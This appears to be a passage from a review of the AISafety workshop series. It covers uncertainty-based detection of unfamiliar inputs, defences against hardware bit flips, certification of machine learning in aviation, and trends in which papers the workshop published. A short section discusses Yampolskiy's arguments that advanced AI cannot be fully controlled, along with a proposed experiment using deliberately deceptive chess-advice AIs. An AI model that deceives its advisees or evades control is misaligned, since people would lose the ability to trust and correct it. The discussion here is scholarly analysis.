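An operational profile drawn from past data helps little with inputs unlike that data. A common safeguard is to have the network estimate its uncertainty, and to hand uncertain cases to a person or a backup system. *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, by Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, tested whether such estimates are enough to detect unfamiliar inputs.

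Schwaiger and colleagues compared several leading uncertainty methods on image classification, using measures chosen for safety-critical applications. Any such method needs an uncertainty threshold above which the system rejects an input. A strict threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects familiar ones that the network would have classified correctly. They found that the methods could catch a portion of the unfamiliar inputs with a reasonable loss of overall accuracy, but were not sufficient on their own for reliable detection.

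Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* offers a theoretical explanation of why a large family of these methods fails. It covers classifiers built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space. As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, the gap between the scores for two classes therefore tends to grow steadily, and the network can become more confident. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

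This makes the workshop paper's negative finding more credible, because there is now a reason to expect it. It is weaker evidence that later research took up the paper, since Ulmer and Cinà set out to explain a pattern that several groups had found. Schwaiger and Roscher, two of the workshop paper's authors, also worked with Henne and others on a related comparison. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* treats a network's failure to detect its own likely mistakes as a major obstacle to safety-critical use.

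### Containing the damage from a flipped bit

A network can also fail because of a hardware error in the computer running it. Cosmic radiation, for instance, can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1. The effect depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a network's weights as 32-bit numbers, in which eight bits, the exponent, set the scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, giving roughly 3 × 10³⁶. The error then spreads through later layers and can change the network's output.

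*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) studied a defence that requires little computation and no retraining. Engineers run the fault-free network on many training images and record the largest and smallest values at selected points. They then insert layers that check each value against these bounds.

The methods differ in what they do with a value outside the bounds. If the upper bound is 10, an existing method called Ranger replaces any larger value with 10, and another, Clipper, replaces it with 0. Geissler and colleagues' Backflip estimates what the value was before the flip. It changes 10³⁰ to 0, because only a flip of the highest exponent bit could have produced such a large value, but it changes 1,000 to 2 and 15 to 10. Geissler and colleagues also tried rebuilding damaged values from the average of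 undamaged parts of the same layer.

The experiments used three image classifiers. Flipping one random bit in the weights made a network misclassify between 1.8% and 2.4% of the images it had previously classified correctly, depending on the network. Ten flips among the sign and exponent bits made it misclassify at least half. Clipper and Backflip reduced the error rate to about 1% or less for faults in the weights, and to below 0.5% for faults in the network's temporary values. The more elaborate reconstruction methods were not clearly better than Clipper, which simply deletes the suspicious value.

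Geissler and colleagues presented these results as evidence for part of a safety case. For each type of fault, they write

P(loss) = P(fault) · [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

and multiply the result by the severity of the harm. To estimate severity, they used traffic-camera images and counted an error as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian classified as a car or as background. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of the most frequent critical confusion caused by weight faults, pedestrian to car.

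Geissler and colleagues calculate risk given that a fault has occurred. They treat P(fault) as a fixed property of the hardware and do not estimate it, so they report the relative reduction in risk but not the risk that remains. They count separately the cases where the calculation produces infinite or undefined values. With ten weight faults, this still happened on 22% of images in one protected network and 26% in another. They assume that a vehicle would notice these failures and could stop or switch to a backup, which is plausible for a car at low speed but much harder to arrange for an aircraft.

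Members of the group published further work on hardware faults at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, in 2022 and 2023, then returned to AISafety with *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024). *Global Clipper* cites the 2021 paper, shares three authors with it, and extends the defence to transformers, the type of network behind large language models and many newer vision systems.

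Earlier methods check values only at activation layers, which is often enough in a convolutional network because each part processes a small patch of the image. A transformer's self-attention blocks combine information from the whole image through large linear layers, so a fault there can spread everywhere before any check catches it. Global Clipper therefore also checks the linear layers. It replaces any value that is infinite, undefined or outside the recorded bounds with zero.

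Syed and colleagues ran about 3.3 million tests on two transformer-based object detectors and two convolutional ones. A single flipped bit could make a detector report objects that were not there or miss real ones. On the transformer DINO-DETR, the Global Clipper method reduced the share of faulty results to nearly 0% for faults in temporary values and below about 3% for faults in weights, so the abstract's figure of 0% is slightly too low. On one driving dataset, weight faults cut the detector's accuracy score from 86.9 to 81.6, and the method restored it.

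The same method worked less well on Lite-DETR, a closely related model, where the researchers had to cap out-of-bound values at the bound in the linear layers, as Ranger does, and delete them only at the activation layers. That version cut faulty results from 4.5% to 0.5% for faults in temporary values. An engineer would probably need to test the method on each new architecture before trusting it, even if the architecture resembles one where it already works. Protecting only two of the four linear layers in each block did about as well as protecting all four, which keeps the extra computation small.

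### Certifying machine learning for aircraft

Aviation software rules depend on engineers being able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code and show that tests have exercised those lines. Neither step works for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from learned weights, and the code that runs them is so simple that a single test can exercise all of it.

EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this. Gabreau of Airbus and Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai of Thales presented the committee's plans at SafeAI in February 2021, in *EUROCAE WG114*. That August, they and Baptiste Lefevre, also of Thales, set out the plans in a position paper for AISafety.

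They added a stage between designing the whole system and writing its software. In this stage, engineers turn the system's requirements into separate requirements for the data and for the model. They assemble the training data and a separate test set, then design, train and check the model. Finally, they describe the model precisely enough for others to reproduce it on the aircraft's computer, which may differ a lot from the machines used in training.

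Gabreau and colleagues noted a problem with using data as the specification. If the dataset defines what the system should do, there is no independent standard for judging the dataset wrong. For example, if a runway detector's training images include no snow, only a separate written requirement to operate in winter would reveal the gap. They also limited the first version of the standard to models that stop learning before they enter service.

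The committee expected to publish by mid-2023, which its leaders called a very ambitious timeframe. It has missed that date by more than three years:

| When | Status of the standard, ED-324/ARP6983 |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Publication planned for mid-2023 |
| August 2025 | Draft open for public comment; publication planned for June 2026 |
| October 2026 | Still a draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

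The 2025 entries come from EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) and EUROCAE/SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator. The latest target comes from the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which also lists supporting documents due in June 2027. One of these documents will examine what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

Engineers began trying the approach long before the standard was ready. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses assurance cases to show how a developer might meet the planned objectives, with the collision-avoidance system ACAS-Xu as its example. A journal article, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, describes the new development stage in more detail and compares it with existing guidance from aviation and other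 industries.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply its general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards those more specific requirements in September 2026.

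## Who took part, and how did the work divide between engineering and alignment?

The last AISafety workshop, in 2024, also had a keynote on rules for machine learning in aircraft. Most of the invited talks on record and about two thirds of the published papers were about safety engineering. At least five of the 21 papers in the first volume were about long-term alignment, but none of the papers from 2023 or 2024 were.

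### Invited speakers

Speakers are on record for three of the six editions:

| Year | Speaker | Subject | What the talk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | John McDermid | Safety assurance of autonomous systems | A paper in the proceedings |
| 2021 | Simon Burton | Safety and complexity in automated driving | A recording on YouTube and probably a journal article |
| 2024 | Konstantin Dmitriev | Aviation rules for AI, with a certification case study | A title in the preface |
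| 2024 | Loïc Cantat | Findings of the Confiance.ai programme | A title in the preface |
| 2024 | Yonah Welker | Ability-centred AI and policy | A title in the preface |

Burton was a research director at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS). In a student essay, *AI Complexity, Autonomy, Criticality, … but Safety?*, Valdez (2021) described Burton's keynote as an argument for treating engineers and users as part of the system. Burton's example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had detected the pedestrian but did not keep a stable representation of the obstacle. A better image classifier would have fixed that, but the safety driver was also distracted, the company's engineering and management processes had failed, and Arizona did not regulate such tests closely enough.

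Burton also proposed requiring the car's perception system to detect each nearby pedestrian often enough, over a sequence of images, to confirm where that person is. If a detector found a pedestrian in 90% of images and its misses were independent, it would miss the same person three times in a row in only one of every 1,000 three-image sequences. But someone who is hard to recognise in one image is usually hard to recognise in the next, so the true rate could be much higher. An engineer would have to test whole sequences to measure it.

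*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and Garnett, 2021), a journal article with nearly the same title as the keynote, probably contains much of the same argument. It offers a framework for the factors that make automated driving complex. Burton later returned to AISafety as an author, with a 2023 paper on using explainable machine learning in safety analyses.

Confiance.ai, the subject of a 2024 talk, was already well established by then. SafeAI's *Program* for 2022 describes it as Europe's largest initiative to build a software platform for trustworthy AI engineering, and gives it a 90-minute session. Aviation was also a recurring subject. SafeAI had keynotes on it in 2021 and 2022, and Ganesh Pai, who gave the 2022 keynote, was on AISafety's programme committee in 2024.

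### The AI Safety Landscape

The AI Safety Landscape, the organisers' attempt to map the whole field, took up the second day of the 2019 workshop. SafeAI's *AI Safety Landscape* (2020), a set of slides, lists the aims of the first meeting: to agree provisionally on what AI safety covers, to divide it simply into broad categories, and to plan how to coordinate with similar projects. The organisers scheduled a second meeting at Bloomberg for 6 February 2020, the day before that year's SafeAI workshop.

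Very little of this appeared in the proceedings. The organisers invited short position papers on the Landscape in 2019 and 2020, but the 2019 volume has no section for them. McDermid spoke on the second day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019 Workshop*, so his paper may be the only one in the volume to come from that programme. The 2020 volume has a Landscape session with one paper, by McDermid and Yan Jia. By 2021 the organisers had dropped the Landscape category from AISafety's call.

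McDermid and Jia's paper, "Safety of Artificial Intelligence: A Collaborative Model", divides the work on a system into three layers. Safety engineers work on the hazards of the whole system at the top, machine learning specialists on the learned component in the middle, and software engineers on the code at the bottom. The paper's example is a system that uses reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis. The model is a useful plan for how several professions can work on one product, but it is much narrower than a map of the field.

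The organisers of another 2019 workshop chose their categories in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), they divided safety research into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). They also wanted to bring near-term and long-term researchers together, and each category included both kinds of problem, such as fairness and side effects under specification. The AISafety organisers had a harder task because they wanted general agreement on the categories before using them.

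### Authors who came back

Leaving out 2022, four people wrote or co-wrote at least three papers:

| Author | Papers | Editions | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 4 | 2021 | Limits on controlling advanced AI |
| Karsten Roscher | 4 | 2020, 2021, 2023 | Robustness and unfamiliar inputs |
| Adrian Schwaiger | 3 | 2019, 2020, 2021 | Uncertainty and robustness |
| Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas | 3 | 2020, 2021 | Adversarial attacks on image classifiers |

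Roscher and Schwaiger belonged to the Fraunhofer IKS group, which had six papers in all. York, Intel, DeepMind and CEA List, a French public research institute, had two each. Both of DeepMind's were in 2019. Shashank Kotyan co-wrote two of Vargas's papers. Vahid Behzadan and William Hsu had two papers in 2019, on attacking and watermarking trained agents, and Rachel Freedman had two in 2020.

The engineers were much more likely to return. Roscher, Schwaiger, Vargas, McDermid and several of the Intel authors all published in at least two editions. Among people whose papers could count as alignment, only Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester did so, in 2019 and 2021. Freedman, Yampolskiy and the DeepMind researchers each published in only one edition.

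Three organisers published papers in volumes they were editing: McDermid in 2020, Xiaowei Huang in 2021, and Huáscar Espinoza in 2020 and 2023. Their four papers, out of 72, were all on engineering. Reviewers knew who the authors were, so there was some risk of favouritism, but four papers are too few to have changed the balance of subjects. Andreas Theodorou co-wrote a 2019 paper and Fabio Arnez a 2020 one, and both later became organisers and edited volumes.

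The organisers had links to both sides of the field. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, edited all six volumes. CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risk, sponsored the workshop in 2019 and again in 2021, when CEA, the Partnership on AI and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme were also sponsors.

### Yampolskiy's four papers

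Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In "Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence", a 2021 poster paper, he argues that people cannot fully control sufficiently advanced AI. He had made the case at length in a 2020 preprint, *On Controllability of AI*. One of its arguments is that no machine can obey every order, because an order to disobey creates a paradox in which the machine cannot fully comply whatever it does.

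Complete control is arguably too high a standard. Engineers cannot build a bridge that will stand under every possible load, but they can build one that is very unlikely to fall. Similarly, the paradox rules out obedience to every conceivable order, but an AI could still reliably accept the order to shut down. Designers need to know how much control is achievable, and this kind of impossibility result doesn't help much with that.

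A defender of Yampolskiy's view could reply that "very unlikely" is not good enough if one failure would be permanent. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. This is a stronger argument than the paradox, but it depends on the yearly risk staying at 1%. If better methods halved the risk every year, the total would stay below 2% however long people ran the system. So the disagreement is mostly about whether control methods can keep improving faster than AI becomes harder to control, which a logical proof cannot settle.

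Yampolskiy later extended the argument in a survey and a book. He and Mario Brcic posted the survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, within two weeks of the workshop, and Valdez cites it for the claim that proving an AI system reliable is impossible in the most general case. Yampolskiy's book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, came out in 2024. As with the side-effect papers, the earlier preprint makes it hard to credit the workshop with this later work.

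Another of the four papers, written with James Miller, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong, proposes an experiment with chess "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. Researchers would train some oracles to help a player and others to give deceptively bad advice, without telling the player which kind is advising. Chess programs are already far better than people, so the player would face a small version of the problem of taking advice from a more intelligent system that might be hostile. Of the other two papers, one, written with William Howe, is about ambiguous communication as a source of AI failures, and the other is about the differences between human and machine intelligence.

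### Sorting the papers

The counts below group papers by the problem in the title, or by the argument where the title is unclear. A paper counts as long-term alignment if it concerns whether an agent will pursue what people intend or whether people can control it, and if the problem would remain in a much more capable agent. Ethics and policy covers fairness, accountability, law and the moral choices of present-day systems. Safety-critical engineering covers making components reliable, testing them, defending them against attack and certifying them. The ranges show how much the counts vary with the classification of doubtful papers.

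| Year | Papers | Engineering | Ethics and policy | Alignment | Alignment, without posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 | 9–10 | 3–7 | 5–8 | 4–6 |
| 2020 | 16 | 12 | 0–2 | 2–4 | 1–2 |
| 2021 | 18 | 11–12 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| 2023 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 8 | 6–8 | 0–2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 46–50 | 6–15 | 10–17 | 5–9 |

Freedman's 2020 paper on kidney exchange, the matching of donors with patients, could count as either engineering or alignment. It concerns a present-day medical system, but working out what to do when people's values differ is also an alignment problem.

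Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on causal decision theory is hard to classify for a different reason. It isn't about any particular AI system, but it fits the other two categories even less well, so the table lists it under alignment. A 2023 paper, "An open source perspective on AI and alignment with the EU AI Act", has "alignment" in its title but is about complying with a law, so it belongs under policy.

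The table leaves out 2022 because session headings alone are not enough to classify the papers. The six headings in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)* (2022) cover ethics, safety assessment, robustness and similar subjects, and none mentions alignment. No heading mentioned alignment in 2021 either, yet at least three alignment papers were among that year's posters.

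At least one paper from 2022 is clearly engineering. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed looked for the conditions under which a classifier of handwritten digits fails. They used an image-generating network with internal settings for features such as noise, stroke shape and brightness. They measured how much a small change to each setting lowered the classifier's score for the correct digit. They then turned up the most damaging settings one at a time until that score fell to 50%, which produced images the classifier was close to misclassifying.

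The classifier was 97% accurate on its test data, but the method showed that it performed worse on degraded 3s and 9s than on degraded 0s and 7s. An engineer could use these results to decide what further data to collect. The test covered only small images of digits with added blur and noise, which are very different from the images a car's camera takes.

### Why did the alignment papers disappear?

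Smaller volumes probably don't fully explain the lack of alignment papers in 2023 and 2024. Even on the low count, 18% of the papers from 2019 to 2021 were about alignment. If each of the 17 papers in 2023 and 2024 independently had an 18% chance of being about alignment, the probability of getting none would be about 3%. The real probability is higher, because alignment papers tended to come in groups, such as Yampolskiy's four.

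The end of the posters explains more of the drop in alignment papers. By 2021 the ordinary sessions were down to at most one alignment paper, and posters kept that year's total up. The 2023 and 2024 volumes have no posters, so the drop to zero in 2023 looks more sudden than it was. Losing a few authors also mattered a great deal. Without Yampolskiy's papers, the 2021 count would have been zero or one.

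The organisers still included the original long-term topics in AISafety's 2024 call. In that year's preface, Pedroza and colleagues write that the field must bridge short-term and long-term perspectives. They also say that the workshop had a particular focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight titles dblp lists under *AISafety@IJCAI 2024* mentions it. The remark about reinforcement learning may be left over from 2023, when AISafety merged with the Safe RL workshop.

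Some authors may have preferred other venues. In 2022 SafeAI, the same organisers' winter workshop, included an invited talk on measuring misalignment between agents, a paper on AI systems that manipulate people's preferences and a poster on near-term AI as an existential risk factor. The organisers could therefore still attract this kind of work, although that doesn't show that its authors had considered and rejected AISafety. Competition also can't be the full explanation, since the Safe ML workshop took place in 2019, when AISafety had its largest share of alignment papers.

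By 2024 the reviewers came largely from engineering. The programme committee had 41 members, at least 12 of whom had published at AISafety. The committee included people from Intel, NVIDIA, Audi, BMW, Renault and Thales, but nobody from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. An alignment researcher might reasonably have expected more useful comments from reviewers elsewhere. But the committee may have changed because alignment researchers had already stopped coming.
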